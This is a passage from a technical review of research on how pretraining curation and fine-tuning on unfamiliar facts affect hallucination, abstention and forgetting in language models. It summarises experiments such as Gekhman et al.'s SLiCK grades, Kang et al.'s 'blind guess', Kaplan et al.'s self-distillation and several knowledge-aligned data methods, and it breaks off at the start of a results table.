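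Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, write that textbook-style curation significantly reduces hallucination. But the figures they give for curation in their comparison of prevention methods measure memorization, which fell from 1.926% to 0.189%, and perplexity (how well a model predicts text), which improved. These figures come from a study of removing duplicates, where memorization means copying training text word for word. A model that copies less doesn't necessarily hallucinate less, and Miao and Kearns found that repeating some examples reduced hallucination in their models.

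Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, credit retrieval, rather than their curated training data, with combating hallucination. They preferred to train their small models for reasoning and let them look facts up. They built a "textbook-like" corpus of 57 billion tokens by scoring samples from candidate datasets. A sample earned two points for explaining something well and one for clean text, and lost two for toxic content. Accuracy earned no points, and they acknowledge that they couldn't always check the facts. Their two models scored 39% and 40% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The other small models they list scored between 37% and 46%.

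Textbook style can also hide new errors. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) picked keywords at random from web text and had a model such as Mistral-7B write textbook chapters about them. The instructions stressed accuracy, but a model that lacks the facts about a topic can still write a fluent chapter that contains mistakes. A model trained on that chapter then learns those mistakes in the same authoritative style.

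### Experiments that change only the pretraining data

A direct test would train two models in the same way, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, then count their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers have done the training step several times. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 from scratch on 172 billion tokens, either filtered or chosen at random. Filtering significantly improved results on eight common tasks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of text with filtered versions, some of which kept as little as 13% of it. In larger models, the loss curves for filtered and unfiltered text crossed, and they crossed earlier as the models grew, so a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one.

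It is also unclear how much filtering makes web text resemble the work of careful authors. Developers usually train a classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that models trained on the filtered pages may predict only part of the high-quality set well. This weakens the argument that models learn careful habits from curated text, since the filtered pages may not reflect those habits.

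Higher benchmark scores can also mislead. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewriting web text as tables raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.72 points over filtered web text but lowered a commonsense score. The paper warns against confusing general data quality with how closely the data's format matches a benchmark.

These experiments measured loss or task performance. No study found for this report changes only the pretraining filter and then measures calibration or abstention, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that abstention research had skipped pretraining. PleIAs came fairly close by training three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data (SYNTH, English Wikipedia or educational PDFs). The Wikipedia and PDF models needed fine-tuning before they could give valid multiple-choice answers, and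 even then the SYNTH model led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tasks and 11–14 on open-ended ones. PleIAs could test abstention by asking all three models about subjects missing from their training data, but it would first have to remove the refusals from SYNTH and give all three models the same fine-tuning.

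## What happens when fine-tuning teaches facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact trains the model to write something it can't recall. If a base model can't produce the coke figure, 24.8, enough repetition will teach it to write 24.8 when asked the coke question. The worry is that it also learns a general habit of writing a precise figure whether or not it has one.

Researchers had suspected this for some years. In 2021, Leo Gao pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a human demonstrator may know more than the model learning from them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea well known in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reported that he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on that graph and outputs tokens. If the demonstrators answer every question from their own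 knowledge, the model may learn to output an answer even where its graph has a gap. Goldberg (2023) discussed the same worry in an essay on why imitating human answers might not be enough.

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues at the Technion and Google Research, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, on short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as "Where was X born?" and "Who is X married to?" Every training answer was true and had the same plain format. The researchers varied only how well the answers matched what the model already knew.

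### Four grades of knowing

To find out whether the base model knew a fact, Gekhman and colleagues asked for it 170 times, using a procedure they call SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge):

1. Build ten prompts for the question. Each one starts with four other questions of the same kind and their answers, chosen at random.
2. For each prompt, let the model write one answer greedily, taking the most likely token at every step. This gives ten answers.
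3. For each prompt, draw 16 more answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). This gives 160 answers.
4. Count how many of each match the correct answer exactly.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Random draws | Example | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 26% |
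| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 18% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 33% |

A fact counts as known if the model answers correctly even once in 170 tries, which is a generous threshold. The Unknown grade still held up well, since no model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning. Exact matching rejects some good answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that ten were either paraphrases of the official answer or broader or narrower versions of it.

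### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown examples in fine-tuning sets of 6,142 examples each. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about different people and places, so the model could answer them only with facts from pretraining.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unfamiliar ones. If training stopped at that point (early stopping), removing the unfamiliar examples from the data gave nearly the same score. With further training, the model fitted the unfamiliar examples too, and its test accuracy fell. Removing them from the data then raised accuracy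 substantially, and the gain was larger when they made up more of the data.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from all their mixtures and epochs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has fitted, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unfamiliar examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half is unfamiliar, and early in training the model has fitted 90% of the known half and 10% of the unfamiliar half. Then K is 0.45 and U is 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%, which is 3.4 points lower. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The predicted fall is therefore roughly the right size, but both predicted accuracies are a few points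 too low.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one grade of fact at a time.

| Fine-tuning data | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

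Training on Unknown facts alone lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions far more than it raised accuracy on Unknown ones. HighlyKnown questions are those the base model had answered correctly in all ten greedy attempts. Between early stopping and the last epoch, accuracy on them fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while accuracy on Unknown test questions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%.

The best training set was made of MaybeKnown facts, which the model only sometimes gets right, rather than HighlyKnown facts, which it always gets right. Compared with training on HighlyKnown examples, training on MaybeKnown examples raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. Practice on half-known facts seems to help a model retrieve other half-known facts. A curator who kept only the facts the model always gets right would lose this benefit.

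The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues left seven relations, such as "Who founded X?", out of the fine-tuning data and tested the models on them. A linear fit of the same form had smaller coefficients, +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unfamiliar ones. Learning where an obscure village is can therefore make a model slightly worse at recalling who founded a company.

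### Lost answers are not missing abstentions

Gekhman and colleagues count a hallucination when the fine-tuned model gets wrong a fact that the base model knew, according to the SLiCK test. People often cite their experiment as proof of a broader claim, that unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up when it doesn't know. But nearly all of the models in the study answered every question, so their hallucination rate, measured as the share of the questions they didn't get right that they answered anyway, stayed at 100% while their accuracy fell.

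When fine-tuning makes a model forget facts, the model makes more false statements because it gives wrong answers where it used to give right ones. But a model could forget the same facts and say "I don't know" each time, which would make it less useful without making it hallucinate more.

One further test did allow abstention. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half mixture and replaced the answer to every unfamiliar question with "I don't know". They report coverage and accuracy on the questions answered, which convert into the following shares of all test questions:

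| Label on unfamiliar examples | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels cut wrong answers from 57% of questions to 22%, and the hallucination rate from 100% to about 35%. Right answers also fell by nearly 7 points, which suggests that at least that many of the abstentions were over-refusals. Long training lowered right answers by about 2 points with the new labels, compared with 4 points with the true labels.

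Relabeling removed thousands of true facts from the training data, but the model trained on the new labels was much better at not going beyond what it knew.

### The default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model writes when it has no answer. They reasoned that an unfamiliar training example gives the model little to work with, because nothing in its weights links the question to the answer. It can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

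P_unf = the single distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here s_i is the label on example i, L is the training loss, and P is the same for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P matches how often each label occurs. Suppose half the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A to D has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, on each of them. A model that gives B and C a probability of one half each has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so it can halve its loss without learning any facts.

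Kang and colleagues tested this case with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They rated a question as less familiar when the base model assigned a lower probability to the right answer. They fine-tuned one model on a set in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on a set in which those answers were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions shifted toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's shifted toward B and C.

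They then moved to TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of 12 tries. Kang and colleagues trained three models on the same questions and changed only the labels:

| Labels | What the model does as questions get less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer everywhere | Gives more and more wrong answers |
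| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions | Says "I don't know" more and more |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | Says "I don't know" about equally often at every level |

The model trained on true answers everywhere had the data a careful curator would choose, yet it guessed instead of abstaining. The model trained on random labels is an even better test of the argument for curated text. Its training data contained as many admissions of ignorance as the data for the model that learned to abstain in the right places, but those admissions were unrelated to what it knew. It learned how often to abstain but not on which questions. The calibrated learner in Kalai and colleagues' theory likewise copies the source's rate of abstention on every question.

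The blind guess also appears in reinforcement learning, where it depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess might be right. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain on them. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better whenever p is below 60%.

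Models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained graders to predict how many true and false facts a short biography or plot summary contained. A grader trained on GPT-3.5's writing scored text on unfamiliar topics far too high, because its training examples included true statements that it could not check. A grader trained on samples from its own base model avoided this problem, because the base model's samples on unfamiliar topics were mostly false and so had low scores. Reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-trained grader produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% when the other grader was used. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

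These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on one task at a time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

### Confident errors arrive with the first real knowledge

Language models already guess before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies. The standard set-up had 64,000 made-up people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. The wording varied between biographies, so a network had to learn the facts and not just the sentences.

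The networks first learned how common each answer was overall. They then hit a long plateau, where they did no better than an ideal guesser who knows only those frequencies. After that, they began to learn which answer went with which individual.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the networks on 16,000 people who never appeared in the training text. During the plateau, a network spread its probability over all the plausible answers about these people, as the thousand-birthday example assumes. Once it began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the unseen people, and its loss on them rose above the ideal guesser's. The training text contained no false biographies that it could have copied.

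Zucchet and colleagues' networks were more confident about unfamiliar names than Kalai and colleagues' theory requires. A model can guess while giving every possible answer a low probability, but these networks gave some answers a high probability, perhaps because a network that has learned to look up names will return something even for a name it has never seen. On average, though, they were less confident about unfamiliar names than about those they had learned, so their probabilities still contained some information about what they didn't know.

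Next, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before the networks had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly reversed the loss. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in pretraining did much less damage. In one run it raised accuracy on 120,000 such people from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse.

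Zucchet and colleagues looked at the two main parts of a transformer layer to find where the damage occurred. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately and appears to store many of the facts. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network without attention, trained to match 8,192 random keys with values, forgot in much the same way as the transformer. These results suggest that fine-tuning damaged the facts stored in the feed-forward part.

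### Does the finding hold for other models?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, which they named as a limitation, but their main result has since held up in three other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in two sizes, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the Unknown facts were left out. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained on known facts alone.

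Accuracy fell more on half-known facts, dropping by 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown questions in the larger models. These facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had found most useful to train on, seem to be the easiest to lose.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on MaybeKnown facts only, which should do little harm, and then graded every fact again. About half of the MaybeKnown facts became HighlyKnown, but about 21% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama 3's dropped at least one grade. Some of that drop is noise. Grades shift a little even when the same model is tested twice, and one wrong greedy answer in ten is enough to lower a HighlyKnown fact's grade. Li and colleagues retested the original models and concluded that fine-tuning caused a large part of the change. So keeping unfamiliar facts out of the data reduces forgetting but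 may not stop it.

Other work generally agrees with the main result. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found more hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts. These studies covered short answers, long-form text and instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge and looking mainly at short questions, but it doesn't dispute the result.

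Findings differ more on how well fine-tuning adds facts in the first place. Kaplan and colleagues' models correctly answered about 95% of questions about unfamiliar facts, but these were the same questions they had trained on. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data, but 0% on questions about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. A model can learn to answer a training question without being able to use the fact elsewhere.

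### Keeping the old facts

Early stopping is the easiest remedy. It ends training before the model has fitted many unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a realistic mixture of tasks, where each task has a different best stopping point. Stopping early also keeps the model from learning most of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried freezing part of the network. When they updated only the attention weights, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward weights gave almost the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding about where the damage occurs.

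Their other method, self-distillation, is for developers who do want the new facts. They fine-tuned the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of it as the teacher. Then they trained on the full mixture with an extra penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

loss = next-token loss + λ × (divergence between the teacher's and the model's token probabilities)

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. These are the results for the small Qwen model:

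| Method | Unfamiliar facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation limited the drop in held-out accuracy to about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the weights did much worse, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. In a related test, making the model match the teacher on the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, while matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect. Fine-tuning seems to need to preserve the ranking of the few plausible answers.

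The advice on freezing is less settled than the table suggests. An appendix to the paper states that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one component of the block should be updated. This is inconsistent with the paper's figures, at least for the small model.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below its level before any fine-tuning. The results point in the same direction as the controlled experiments, but they are weak evidence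 about how large the problem is in ordinary instruction data.

### Imitation, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for why learning unfamiliar facts does harm, and Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them.

- **Imitation.** Every training example contains an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. This is Schulman's explanation. It predicts similar damage from any set of unfamiliar facts.
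- **Limited capacity.** The network has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. This predicts damage that grows with the number of new facts and affects all the old ones about equally.
- **Interference.** The network stores similar things in overlapping ways, so writing a new fact disturbs its neighbors. This predicts damage that depends on how much the new facts resemble the old ones.

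Kaplan and colleagues taught the small Qwen model a list of invented places and the country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts either way.

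Fine-tuning on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the new places had name-like names, and by about 4 points when they had random identifiers. Changing the answers from countries to invented names or random codes made almost no difference, so the damage came from the place names.

Next, Kaplan and colleagues made partly random names by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind of name was to real cities inside the network (1 would mean identical). They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

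| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a vector k_x, its key, and each country y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, and the score for "x is in y" is u_y · W k_x. The model answers with the highest-scoring country. One training step on a new place n in country a changes the score of country y for an old place o by

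η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_n · k_o)

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average country vector, weighted by what the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Suppose a step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 1. If all the keys have length one and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the same step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.7. With an overlap of 0.05, it raises it by only 0.05. After enough such steps, Greece overtakes Italy and the model has forgotten where Milan is. Facts for which the right answer had only a narrow lead go first, which would explain why half-known facts suffer most.

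This account explains why similarity matters, but it can't predict how much the model will forget. In the full version, the risk of forgetting an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. If the measured similarity of 0.45 is taken as the overlap, this product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers. For ten thousand name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, however similar they are. The random identifiers should therefore have caused far more forgetting, but they caused less than half as much. The measured similarity probably includes a large component that all inputs share and that doesn't cause forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting.

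Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least at this scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned a million new facts and lost hardly any old ones. Interference is also the best available explanation for the lost answers that Gekhman and colleagues found. It would explain why the loss was smaller on unrelated kinds of question, where there is presumably less overlap.

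There are two reasons for caution. First, an invented town tests a less common case. Most new facts a model meets in fine-tuning concern something it has already heard of, such as the birthplace of a politician it knows by name, which is why Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts. Second, a model might learn to answer freely only when a question contains a strange code, and carry less of that habit over to questions about real places. Imitation could then produce some of the same pattern.

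More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues tested the imitation explanation on facts the model already knew, while Schulman was concerned with questions it can't answer. On those questions, Kang and colleagues' results favor imitation. They fine-tuned three models from the same base model on the same TriviaQA questions, and changing the labels on the unfamiliar ones was enough to turn guesses into abstentions. Interference between stored facts doesn't explain why a model would say "I don't know" about something it never stored.

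Self-distillation is unlikely to make a model abstain, because the teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' method has just been trained for an epoch to answer every question, and the penalty keeps the new model close to that behavior. The attention-only model was also trained on data in which every question has an answer. Both methods preserve facts the model would otherwise have lost, but neither gives it examples of what to do when it doesn't know the answer.

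## Well-written answers that go beyond what the model knows

Training a model to imitate careful experts may not teach it to leave out what it doesn't know. Experts leave out what they themselves don't know, and the limits of their knowledge rarely match the model's.

Leo Gao argues in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a person who knows a subject well seldom needs to ask questions about it, so a model that imitates this person will ask just as seldom. When the model lacks information that the person had, it in effect picks a plausible value at random and acts as confidently as if it had seen the real one. Nothing alerts the developers when this happens. A model that knows more than the person it imitates can also learn to ask for information it doesn't need.

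The expert who writes the answers can also be another model. According to The Decoder, John Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts they haven't.

### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for fine-tuning on a small set of excellent examples in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The crowd workers also preferred its answers to those of a LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

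Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. To test the effect of data quality separately, they trained a smaller LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered or unfiltered. ChatGPT rated the model trained on filtered answers half a point more helpful on a six-point scale.

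None of these tests counted false statements separately or measured abstention. To make the Stack Exchange answers sound like an AI assistant, Zhou and colleagues dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person. This filter may even have worked against admissions of ignorance, since it would remove most answers containing "I'm not sure" or "I think", and short answers that stop early.

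Judges can also miss mistakes in well-written answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA-style model got many maths problems wrong, but GPT-4o preferred its answers more often. A high preference score is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate, let alone that it knows its limits.

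### More expert answers, fewer true claims

One LIMA answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support a claim about how glial cells migrate in the brain. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the citation as an example of a detail that is probably too obscure for a model to have learned in pretraining.

They tested the effect of such details with LFRQA, a set of long answers that people wrote to questions in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on between 10% and 100% of the set, with and without the LIMA examples. Each model then wrote 500 biographies and described 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark that includes many subjects with no Wikipedia page. An automated checker called FActScore split each text into single claims and looked them up, and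 the truthfulness score is the percentage that were true. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA, and was told to ignore whether the claims were true. A score of 50 means the two were equally informative.

These are the biography results for Llama. The last two columns are for the same training sets after Wu and colleagues removed the claims least familiar to the base model.

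| Training data | Truthfulness | Informativeness | Truthfulness, unfamiliar claims removed | Informativeness, unfamiliar claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of LFRQA | 56.5 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 16.0 |
| All of LFRQA | 50.2 | 15.6 | 70.5 | 10.0 |
| 10% of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 51.0 | 34.7 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| All of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 46.8 | 26.3 | 64.3 | 12.8 |

Training Llama on all the expert answers instead of a tenth of them lowered its truthfulness by about 6 points and also made it less informative. Adding LIMA raised informativeness by 11 to 13 points but lowered truthfulness by 3 to 6. Truthfulness fell in all 16 comparisons, across both models, both benchmarks and all four amounts of LFRQA. Length is probably part of the reason, since a model that says more about a minor politician soon goes beyond what it knows.

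Removing unfamiliar claims is a closer test of the theory. To find them, Wu and colleagues measured how firmly the base model would commit to each claim in the human answers. Take the sentence "Paris has a population of 2 million", and suppose the model gives these probabilities to the next token after "of": 45% to "2", 15% to "two", 20% to "3", 10% to "11" and 10% to "about". A second model sorts these into continuations that mean the same as the original ("2" and "two"), continuations that contradict it ("3" and "11") and the rest, which the method ignores. Then:

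certainty = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)] = 0.60 / 0.90 = 67%

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the certainties of all its tokens. Wu and colleagues labelled the most uncertain quarter of claims unfamiliar and had a language model rewrite each answer without those claims.

The filtering raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 points, but it usually made Llama's answers less informative, and sometimes Qwen's. Besides making the training answers more familiar to the model, it shortens them and replaces an answer with an apology if every claim in it is uncertain. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from brevity or from a few examples of abstention.

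Gekhman and colleagues found little harm from unfamiliar facts when training stopped early, but Wu and colleagues found harm after only three passes through the data. These results are compatible because a short-answer test measures whether the model can still recall a fact, while a biography's score also depends on which claims the model includes. A model that forgot nothing could still score worse because it learned to write longer, more detailed biographies.

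### Flagging the doubtful claims

Filtering throws away true and useful details, so Wu and colleagues also tried keeping them. In this version of their method, which they call UNIT, they leave the human answer unchanged and add a "reflection" that lists the claims the base model was uncertain about. If there are none, the reflection expresses confidence in the whole answer, and if there are more than ten, it describes most of the answer as doubtful. They train the model to write both the answer and the reflection.

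A useful reflection would flag false claims and leave true ones alone. Wu and colleagues scored this as

honesty accuracy = ½ × (share of false claims flagged + share of true claims not flagged)

The models scored between 49% and 55%, where flagging claims at random would score 50%. A model that flagged 30% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones would score 55%, which is not much help to a reader deciding what to check.

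The models were better at predicting their own uncertainty scores, with 57% to 72% on a similar measure. But the scores only weakly indicate whether a claim is true, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Even with the best possible cut-off, flagging claims by these scores would have given an honesty accuracy of only 57% to 66%. Better training could therefore close only part of the gap, and closing the rest would require a better measure of what the model knows.

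### Truer training data, less truthful model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, separated truth from familiarity more directly. They had Llama 2 7B write training biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with documents from a search system. In tests on 183 people, 55% of the model's claims were true with documents, compared with 39% from memory. They then fine-tuned the same base model on each set of biographies and tested it without documents. After training on the biographies written from memory, 37.9% of its claims were true, compared with 35.7% after training on the document-backed ones. Both versions wrote about 13 true claims per biography, but the one trained on document-backed biographies wrote two more false ones.

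A gap of 2 points is weak evidence by itself, but it became much larger after further preference training. Training the model to prefer the document-backed biographies to its own cut the score to 23.5%, with nearly 35 false claims per biography, while training it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies raised the score to 41.6%.

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, object that documents were available when the training answers were produced but not at the test. This is true, but the same mismatch arises with human experts, who can look things up when the model later can't. Lewis and colleagues avoided it in their own experiment, where they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television and always supplied the relevant passage from the manual. They generated one training set with GPT-4o and another with the model itself,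 and used GPT-4o to correct both. Annotators found information that wasn't in the manual in 9 of 100 answers after training on GPT-4o's examples and 7 of 100 after training on the model's own. The test is small, but training on a stronger model's answers did no clear harm when the relevant passage was supplied. This fits the view that the damage comes from facts the model doesn't have access to, not from imitating a better writer.

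Lin and colleagues built a general method on their result, also called FLAME. A model classifies each prompt by whether it calls for facts. For prompts that do, the base model's own answers replace the human one in the training data. Other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep the human answer. Combined with preference training for factual accuracy, this raised the biography score of Llama 2 70B by 5.6 points over standard training and left it about as helpful.

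### Quizzing the model about each claim

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues) compared FLAME with three other ways of making knowledge-aligned data: Wu and colleagues' claim filtering and two new methods. All four started from the same base model, Qwen 3 4B, and the same 3,468 prompts with crowd-written answers from the Open Assistant project.

Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer. It prompts the model to expand that answer, then uses GPT-4o mini to split it into claims, check each against Wikipedia, and write a new answer from the claims that Wikipedia supports. These claims should be both true and already known to the base model.

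Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer instead:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims and picks out those that depend on knowledge. Opinions, simple inferences and details given in the prompt need no test.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers.
4. GPT-5 mini decides whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
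5. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes an abstention.

One human answer correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite deleted the sentence. An ordinary editor would have had no reason to change it. Another human answer correctly traced some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model named a U2 song every time, so Recall Rewrite replaced the training answer with an abstention.

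The quiz also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the Polish-Lithuanian capital in 1596, although nine of the ten answers gave that year. The questions had also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one. The procedure kept 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims and turned 302 answers into abstentions, for about $44 in model fees.

### Half as many true claims, far fewer false ones

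Each fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The number of false claims in this table is calculated from the number and share of true ones.

| Training data | Abstentions | True claims | False claims | Share true | FActScore |
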